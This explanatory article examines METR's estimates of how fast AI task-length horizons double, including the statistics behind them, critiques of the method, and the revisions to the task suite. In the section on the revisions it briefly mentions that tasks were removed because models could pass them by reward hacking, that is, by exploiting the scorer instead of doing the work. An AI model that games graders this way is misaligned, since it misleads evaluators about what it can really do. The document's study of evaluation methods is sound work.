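# AI capability doubling times: the evidence, and how it compares with users' impressions

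## What a doubling-time claim says

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. The best-known doubling time in artificial intelligence concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. In March 2025, METR reported that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete with about a 50% success rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A task's length here means how long a skilled person needs to complete it. The popular version of the claim, that LLM capabilities double every seven months, is broader than this finding. By November 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months.

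Many people who use these models for a living report less dramatic improvement, and some report that the models have got worse. Whether these reports conflict with METR's curve depends on what doubled, which popular descriptions of the curve omit.

### From task length to "capabilities"

The claim that AI capabilities double every few months is older than METR's study. In spring 2024 Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, wrote of "capabilities doubling every 5 to 14 months". In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus followed Mollick's link and found that the study measured the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. That had halved about every 8 months, with a margin of error of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the same range for progress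 equivalent to a doubling of computational power. Reaching last year's score with half the computation makes a model cheaper, but not necessarily better.

METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), came out on 19 March 2025. It tied its result to 170 tasks, chosen to capture skills in research and software engineering, and left open whether the trend holds for real jobs. The accompanying blog post, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), opens more broadly, with "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". (An agent is a model set up to do a task by itself, using tools.) In *The latest AI scaling graph*, written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, Marcus praised the paper but accused METR's blog and tweets of dropping its qualifications. That is a little hard on the blog post, which describes the tasks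 further down and includes a passage on its own limits, though it doesn't mention software until the forecast in its third sentence. METR later added "Software" to the paper's title, which had originally ended in "Long Tasks".

Same-day coverage stayed fairly close to the source. The line under the headline of *AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks* (Lovely, 2025), a news story in *Nature*, still referred to "completing long tasks". *AI is learning to work like you* (Dataconomy, 2025) described AI's "ability to handle long and complex tasks" as doubling every seven months. That wording doesn't mention software, and it applies the doubling to an ability, which task length only describes. It is already close to the slogan. By the end of the month, *Moore's Law for AI agents* (Dharmesh, 2025), a newsletter post, described "capabilities" as doubling every seven months, and the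 tech writer Kiara Fabbri used "power" in the headline *Language Models Are Doubling In Power Every 7 Months*.

Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (July 2025), a summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, uses both "abilities" and "capabilities" and compares their growth to Moore's law, which it states as chips doubling in power about every two years. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Gordon Moore was describing the density of components on a chip, which can be counted.

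Later accounts omit or change different parts of the claim. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a syndicated Sky News story, says near the top that AI is "getting twice as good" every seven months, but explains the chart soundly further down. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint from the *New York Times*, keeps the quantity (the human hours a task takes) but says agents complete such tasks "reliably", when the success rate is only 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) keeps the task length but gives the original plot's doubling time as four months instead of seven. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, a popular explainer, refers to "the length of coding tasks" and is still easy to read, so the other accounts did not have to change the claim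 to be brief.

### The arithmetic

If a quantity x starts at x₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis for this reason. On that axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues obtained their doubling time by fitting a line to the logarithm of task length against each model's release date.

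Setting t to 12 months turns a doubling time into yearly growth, 2^(12/d).

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law, popular version) | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 7 months (METR, March 2025) | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 131 days (METR, January 2026, models since 2023) | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 3.3 | 10 times |

Because d is in the exponent, a change in it that looks modest can have a large effect on growth. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 roughly triples yearly growth. Over two years, it raises growth from about 11-fold to about 100-fold.

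A doubling time depends on the period measured as well as the quantity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the source of the 131 days, also gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Growth per year is under 4-fold at the slower rate and about 17-fold at the faster one.

An error in the starting level affects the forecast much less. If every measured task length is too high by a factor k, correcting the error shifts the whole line down and delays each milestone by d · log₂ k, where d is the doubling time. With a seven-month doubling time, a tenfold error means a delay of 23 months. METR likewise concluded in its blog post that a tenfold error moves the forecast by about two years. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point. This advice holds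 as long as the line stays straight, which is not guaranteed.

Estimates of the slope come with a confidence interval, a range that shows how much the result might change with a different sample. Kwa and colleagues resampled their tasks and test runs at random 10,000 times and refitted the line each time. Their central estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. For the 131-day figure, METR's interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which the same conversion turns into growth of between 4.8 and 10.6 times a year. These intervals reflect chance variation in sampling similar tasks, but they don't measure whether software tasks resemble the rest of what people do at work.

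### Why a percentage score cannot keep doubling

Before METR's chart, people mostly followed AI progress through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. That score can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep doubling. A model that scores 12%, for example, can double its score only three times, to 96%.

Enthusiasts still fit exponential curves to percentages. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, by the blogger splained, reviews four charts that Mollick published in 2026. One showed how often models beat human experts on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The fitted curve stood at 87% on 5 March and had a doubling time of 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April, which is impossible for a win rate.

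Scores like these more naturally follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. Splained took the logistic curve's better fit as evidence that AI progress itself is slowing. The charts do not support that either, as a change of scale shows.

The odds of success are p/(1−p), where p is the probability of solving a task. They are 1 when p is 50%, 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%, and they have no upper limit. Their natural logarithm is called the log-odds, and a logistic curve becomes a straight line on that scale. If a model's odds start at 1 and double every six months, its score over two years goes 50%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%. The percentage gains shrink even though the odds keep doubling. Much of the disagreement over "exponential or logistic" is therefore about which quantity to plot. A score that flattens near 100% is weak evidence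 of a slowdown, and a steep climb through the middle of the range is weak evidence of acceleration.

Percentage scores also mislead when a benchmark's questions cluster at a few levels of difficulty or when some are impossible, as METR noted in a footnote to its blog post. If half the questions are easy and half have no correct answer, scores jump to 50% and stay there however much the models improve.

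A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of their ability. Researchers then write a harder one, whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says METR set out to solve this problem, because no single test had questions easy enough for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR pooled tasks of very different difficulty and placed them all on one scale, the time a human needs to complete them. This scale has no maximum, so task length can in principle double indefinitely.

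METR can still run out of tasks hard enough to show a model's limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and only failures can show where a model's limit lies. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

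### What "twice as good" can mean

A commenter on Marcus's 2024 post asked what a doubling of capabilities would be: twice the score on some test, twice as many things done in the same time, or half the power for a given task. The question is fair because capability, unlike task length, has no obvious unit. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that scoring 6 out of 10 on a maths test rather than 4 does not make someone 50% better at maths, but a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter.

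METR's curve measures the length of tasks that models can complete. A programmer who gives a model the same sort of job every morning is more likely to notice errors, and errors do not halve when that length doubles. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are 4 to 6 times shorter than those it completes half the time. If the gap is fivefold and success follows a logistic curve whose steepness stays the same, doubling the length of tasks a model can complete multiplies its odds of success on any given task by about 1.8. A job that used to fail half the time would then fail 36% of the time, and one that failed 20% of the time would fail 12% of the time. This is a real improvement, but users probably wouldn't call the model "twice as good" after a week's work.

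Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, went further, arguing that a graph built on 50% success "does not address reliable performance. At all." That overstates it, because a model that can manage longer tasks will normally fail less often on short ones. But he is right that the headline number does not give the error rate, which matters more to someone deciding whether to check every line of a model's output.

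Value from use is a separate matter, usually discussed as uplift, meaning how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. In May 2026 METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and showed that the three can differ substantially when people change which tasks they take on. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to build a small charting tool that would have taken a programmer a day. The speed-up is large, but if nobody would have spent a day on the tool, no day has been saved, and the gain is whatever the tool is worth. A small gain in accuracy can also bring a large gain in value if it lets a firm give AI a job it had kept for people.

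### Where impressions come from

Impressions of progress become public in several ways, such as surveys, and each reflects a different sense of "better". In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, though METR said there were reasons to doubt a figure that large. Surveys can cover value, which no coding benchmark measures, but respondents have to imagine how the same months would have gone without the tools.

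Blind votes don't require users to guess about the past. On a website, a user sees two answers to the same request, without the models' names, and votes for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models on much the same log-odds scale as above, except that the odds are now those of one model's answer beating another's. The voter judges a single reply from each model, usually within a minute or so, and learns little about how well either model would do a day's work.

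Usage logs record the tasks people give to models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares usage data from OpenAI and Google with the benchmark trends and argues that the tasks models complete in real work are far shorter than those trends suggest. Logs avoid the errors that poor memory and politeness introduce into users' own reports, but they cover only the tasks people thought worth delegating, and someone still has to judge which of those tasks succeeded.

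The rest of the evidence is anecdotal, and most people learn about the subject through anecdotes. Mollick's case for exponential progress included six AI-generated pictures of otters on aeroplanes, made over three years, with the later ones plainly better than the earliest. Splained asked how the pictures would have looked if they had improved only linearly, without disputing that they had improved.

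## METR's 2025 finding that task length doubles every seven months

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. To estimate the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues timed people on a set of tasks and ran models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to each model's results to find its horizon, and fitted a line through the models' horizons.

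### Timing the tasks

The 170 tasks come from three collections. Ninety-seven are from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and take people between a minute and about 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR wrote the other 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), for this study. Each is a single step that takes 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

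A typical one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia, and a typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One task of just under an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

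METR added the very short SWAA tasks because its early results were unstable. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, it estimated a doubling time of about six months from nine 2023 and 2024 models, but about three months from the 2024 models alone. A longer series would help, but GPT-3, from 2020, fails every task longer than a minute. The SWAA tasks let METR extend the series back to GPT-2 in 2019. Staff wrote these tasks before seeing any model attempt them, so they couldn't pick ones that suited the trend.

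The length of each task comes from human baselines, the measured times of skilled people. METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The contractors who attempted the HCAST tasks had about five years' experience on average and worked in the same computer environment as the models, with their screens recorded. Where n people succeeded, METR took the geometric mean of their times:

t = (t₁ · t₂ · … · tₙ)^(1/n)

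METR averaged people's completion times using the geometric mean. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, this gives two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with Filan (2026), *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that some people take far longer than others and METR didn't want them to dominate the estimate. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a METR post (2026) on the study's limitations that ordinary averages would have been about 25% higher.

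METR's researchers estimated the length of the 21 HCAST tasks that had no valid successful baseline. On RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours and measured how good a result people reached. A model succeeded if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, using a timer precise enough for answers that take two seconds.

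METR's timings include only successful human attempts, which were 286 of the 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench. If someone gives up after six hours, the task can take longer than that, so excluding the attempt makes a hard task look shorter than it is. Kwa and colleagues accept this, and expect the bias to be worst on long tasks, where the success rate was often below half. They argue that many attempts failed for reasons irrelevant to models. Contractors got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged them to abandon a task for one where they expected to earn more.

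### From success rates to a doubling time

METR ran each model on each task about eight times, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. An automatic scorer graded each attempt, and METR converted the grades to success or failure, so partial progress on a hard research problem usually counted as failure.

Some tasks are nearly the same, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. To stop large families of similar tasks from dominating the results, METR weighted each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of four tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

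For each model, METR then fitted a logistic curve relating success to task length:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task and p is the model's probability of success. The fit estimates two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Written as odds, the formula is p/(1−p) = (h/t)^β. If a model has a horizon of one hour and β equal to 1, its odds on a 30-minute task are 2 to 1, a success rate of 67%. On a 15-minute task they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a four-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the paper, was very close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

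The method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers use to place students and exam questions on one scale. Testers usually infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead based a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so they can express a model's ability in minutes and add new models without changing the scores of old ones.

The last step is the straight-line fit against release date:

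ln h = a + b · (release date)

The doubling time, ln 2 / b, was 212 days in the March 2025 version, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. It is 207 days in the revised paper.

This exponential trend accounted for at least 96% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.96). A linear trend, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, fitted poorly, as did a hyperbolic trend, in which it reaches infinity at a definite date. Kwa and colleagues did not try curves with more parameters because they had only 12 frontier models and expected to overfit. They also could not rule out a later plateau, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The good fit is therefore evidence about growth from 2019 to 2025, but little evidence about when that growth might end.

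The slope is also better established than any single horizon. If METR happened to choose easy one-hour tasks, the horizons of all the models that can attempt them would rise together, and the line would move up without its slope changing much. A single horizon can depend on only a few tasks, and on how the curves are fitted. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty used in fitting the curves, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

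### What a two-hour horizon means

Sydney Von Arx, who worked on the study, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were reading too much into the graph, according to Derek Thompson's essay on myths about it. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not to how long a model can run by itself, which is a common misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Completing many short tasks also doesn't give a model a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous one.

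A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with some tasks and wastes time on others, and users can't tell which from the horizon.

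The two hours also refer to the time needed by a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, to use METR's examples. People who already know a codebase can be much faster, and Kwa and colleagues tried to find out by how much. They took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, split one issue in two, and gave the resulting tasks to outside contractors and three models. They then compared the contractors with the people who maintain the code.

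The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The simplest job for a maintainer was writing comments in ten files, which took under five minutes. The contractor needed about an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 or so attempts. Overall, the models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

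Only four issues have times for both groups, so the ratio is rough. But if it held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of work by a person who knows the code. That would explain a good deal of disappointment among experienced programmers, who compare the model with themselves on code they wrote, while METR compares it with someone new to the code.

Filan raised with Rein another odd consequence of measuring difficulty by time. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation can do it about as quickly as most people can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, so METR's scale treats the two tasks as equally hard, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models could already answer questions that stump most people while still failing at errands such as booking a flight, and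 he thinks the time a task takes humans comes closer to measuring how long a chain of actions a model can manage. He called this an open question.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

If a model can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour one by doing eight hours of work twice? The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work a task contains, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon h becomes the agent's half-life:

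S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability that an agent completes it, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord proposes that this happens because long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h · log₂(1/0.8) = h · log₂(1.25), or about 0.32h. The 80% horizon should therefore be roughly a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With a seven-month doubling time, models should reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% reliability about four years after they reach 50%.

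Ord fitted his curves to METR's data for six models and found that they did about as well as METR's overall, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. He had not run a formal statistical comparison. The 80% horizons give a quick check:

| Model, as first measured | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
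| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 93 min |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the example Ord used. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025, it is more than three times too high. With a half-life of 289 minutes, Opus 4.5 should succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80%. Its success rates on short and long tasks differed less than a constant half-life would imply.

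Ord had anticipated that this could happen if some tasks are harder per minute than others. The average success rate would then fall more gently than a single decay curve, because the hard tasks bring it down early and the easy ones hold it up later. GPT-5's results look like such a mixture, with a third of tasks always solved and a third never solved. An agent could therefore have a constant failure rate within each task even if the combined results don't fit one.

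The 27-minute figure also depends on how METR fits its curve. As Kwa points out, the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower its 80% horizon. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The comparison is good evidence against using a third as a standard conversion from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, but weaker evidence against Ord's account of why agents fail.

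People don't follow the constant-hazard curve either. METR's contractors succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, though he adds that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern. Models have been getting better at recovery. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, though it was failing on harder tasks.

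### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to do badly on the same tasks even after allowing for task length, so something besides length makes tasks hard for models. They suspected a quality they called messiness, and scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 features of it. These include whether a mistake can be undone, whether the environment changes while the agent works, and whether the instructions leave out part of what counts as success.

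Each additional point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8% relative to what the task's length predicted. The tasks were fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 out of 16, with none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so METR's suite has no tasks as messy as this quite ordinary kind of professional work.

The rate of improvement, however, was about the same on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Within the range METR tested, messiness seems to have lowered success rates by a fixed amount without slowing improvement. If that also holds for much messier work, a user with messy problems would see the same progress later.

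Messiness is also hard to judge. In one experiment, METR took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents and made it messier by giving the files meaningless names. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions used the name "AR report", but the file was called "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. The messy version's instructions left out the name, and o1 searched more widely.

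### Whether the human times can be trusted

In the harshest criticism of the study, *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. No model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks this should have been the headline result.

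METR has conceded much of the premise. Its measurements page describes the tasks as much cleaner than real economically valuable work. Kwa explained that this is hard to avoid because AI companies can train on any task that a computer can grade, so models are likely to do better on such tasks than on the rest of their work. But the 30% figure is not a fair replacement for the headline figure. Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so models would do worse on them even if messiness had no effect. A percentage would also bring back a ceiling on scores, which METR was trying to avoid.

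Witkin's more serious complaint is about the people METR timed. He thinks their times are too long, which inflates the models' horizons. METR recruited its HCAST contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and by his estimate ended up with about three successful times per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on a task got the bonus for speed, so Witkin reasons that the average contractor earned more by working slowly. He also cites the gap between contractors and maintainers, and METR's review of 50 recordings, in which contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

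He is probably right about the direction of the error. METR says on its measurements page that its times likely overestimate how long an expert would take, because the contractors had so little context. The pay could have had mixed effects, since it may have encouraged contractors to linger over tasks they expected to finish and quit the ones they didn't.

Witkin argues that the errors in METR's human task times may not be uniform, which would defeat the usual defence that a uniform error shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A two-second task can't get much shorter, but a specialist might need only two hours for a task that takes a contractor ten. Correcting the times would then shorten the longest tasks most and lengthen the doubling time. He adds that METR's confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because METR treated the human times as fixed when calculating it.

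Witkin reports that METR had not commented by the time his article appeared. Kwa doesn't mention Witkin in his post of 22 January 2026, but he addresses several of the same points. He writes that adding random noise to the human times made little difference to METR's results. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would not change the doubling time much.

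A rough calculation supports Kwa, though readers may disagree about what counts as "not much". Suppose METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks 18-fold, the largest gap it found between contractors and maintainers, and its shortest tasks not at all, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time would be about ten months instead of seven, and horizons would grow 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, which is noticeably slower but still exponential. Leaving out failed attempts also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it makes the long tasks look too short.

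The defence is weaker for short periods. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress sped up in 2025. Such an error has little effect on the six-year trend, which spans a wide range of task lengths, but it may matter over a single year, when all the leading models fall within the same few hours of the scale.

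Kwa did not answer one of Witkin's points. According to Witkin, about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in METR's study, and 11 of those had public solutions. METR keeps most of its tasks private to avoid this problem. If the public solutions helped all models equally, the measured doubling time would stay the same, but newer models may have memorised more of them, which would make progress look faster than it was.

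### Whether 50% is too low a bar

Gary Marcus accepts more of the work than Witkin does, but he objects to the vertical axis of METR's graph. He and Davis argue that the four minutes it gave for GPT-4 are arbitrary, because one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 would reach 50% success at 30 seconds, and another on which it would do so at 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues largely agree, writing that a time horizon is always relative to a set of tasks and to the people timed on them. A different set would change GPT-4's horizon, but it would change the doubling time only if it changed the horizons of older and newer models by different factors. METR and others later measured other sets of tasks, which is the way to check this.

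Marcus's other objection is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours in May 2026, and commentators announced that it had broken the graph. Marcus replied that it had done so only at 50%, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. Kwa doesn't dispute that many jobs need a higher success rate. He wrote that some are worth automating only above 98%, and that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task to AI.

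METR's main reply is that the choice of success threshold makes little difference to the trend. In the first version of the paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. They grow at about the same rate if the curve's slope, β, stays about the same from model to model, but β can change. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, as first measured, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, from 59 minutes to 289, while the 80% horizon didn't quite double. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the flattening that Kwa described may account for part of the gap. Still, a user who cared about reliability could have seen much less progress between those two models than the headline 50% horizon suggested.

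Nobody has measured the horizon at 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability, but the existing data hardly constrain how long the 99% horizon is. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives about four minutes, while METR's logistic curve, extended to 99%, gives about seven seconds.

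## How revisions to METR's task suite changed the doubling time

METR's first revision of its task suite changed the doubling time because it shifted the horizons of older and newer models by different factors. In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite, which it now calls TH1, with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It removed 15 tasks, added 73 from the HCAST collection and changed the description or human time of another 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or rewrote had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work.

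The suite also needed more long tasks. TH1 had only 14 that take a person eight hours or more, and the upper end of its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. TH1.1 has 31 such tasks and brought that ratio down to 2.3. But METR had human baselines for only five of the 31, and its staff or outside experts estimated the length of the rest. METR calculates its intervals as if every task length were known exactly, so adding tasks with estimated lengths narrows the interval even if the estimates are poor.

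### Why only the recent trend changed

METR published the doubling time for three periods under both suites.

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. METR reused the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold, so the early end of the trend line did not move. At the late end, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, about a seventh of one doubling on a line that covers more than 12 doublings.

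The models in between moved much more.

| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

TH1.1 lowered the estimated time horizons of 2023 models and raised those of 2025 models, so a trend line starting in 2023 became steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, 986 days apart, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times under TH1 and 6.5 times under TH1.1. About four fifths of that difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4.

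METR attributes the changes mostly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect of the move, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both.

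The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is just inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks. In fact, 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks came from the old one, some with changes. METR had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks, so it thinks they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend.

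### One pair of models, two doubling times

Headlines often compare a new model with the previous leader. If two models come out Δ days apart and have horizons h₁ and h₂, the doubling time between them is

d = Δ / log₂(h₂/h₁).

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 109 days later. Under TH1, the horizon rose from 138 to 289 minutes, or 1.07 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 102 days. Under TH1.1, it rose from 214 to 320 minutes, or 0.58 doublings, which gives 188 days. The revision made the trend since 2023 look faster, but it made progress between these two models look much slower because it raised GPT-5's horizon by far more than Opus 4.5's. Both doubling times are very uncertain, since even under TH1.1 the intervals for the horizons run from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 170 to 729 for Opus 4.5.

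Doubling times calculated from models released closer together can be absurd. METR published a horizon of 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. Opus 4.5, released five days later, has a horizon of 289 minutes, so the doubling time would be about a week. Two months of such noisy measurements can't show where METR's curve was steepest, though Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* places that point in November and December 2025.

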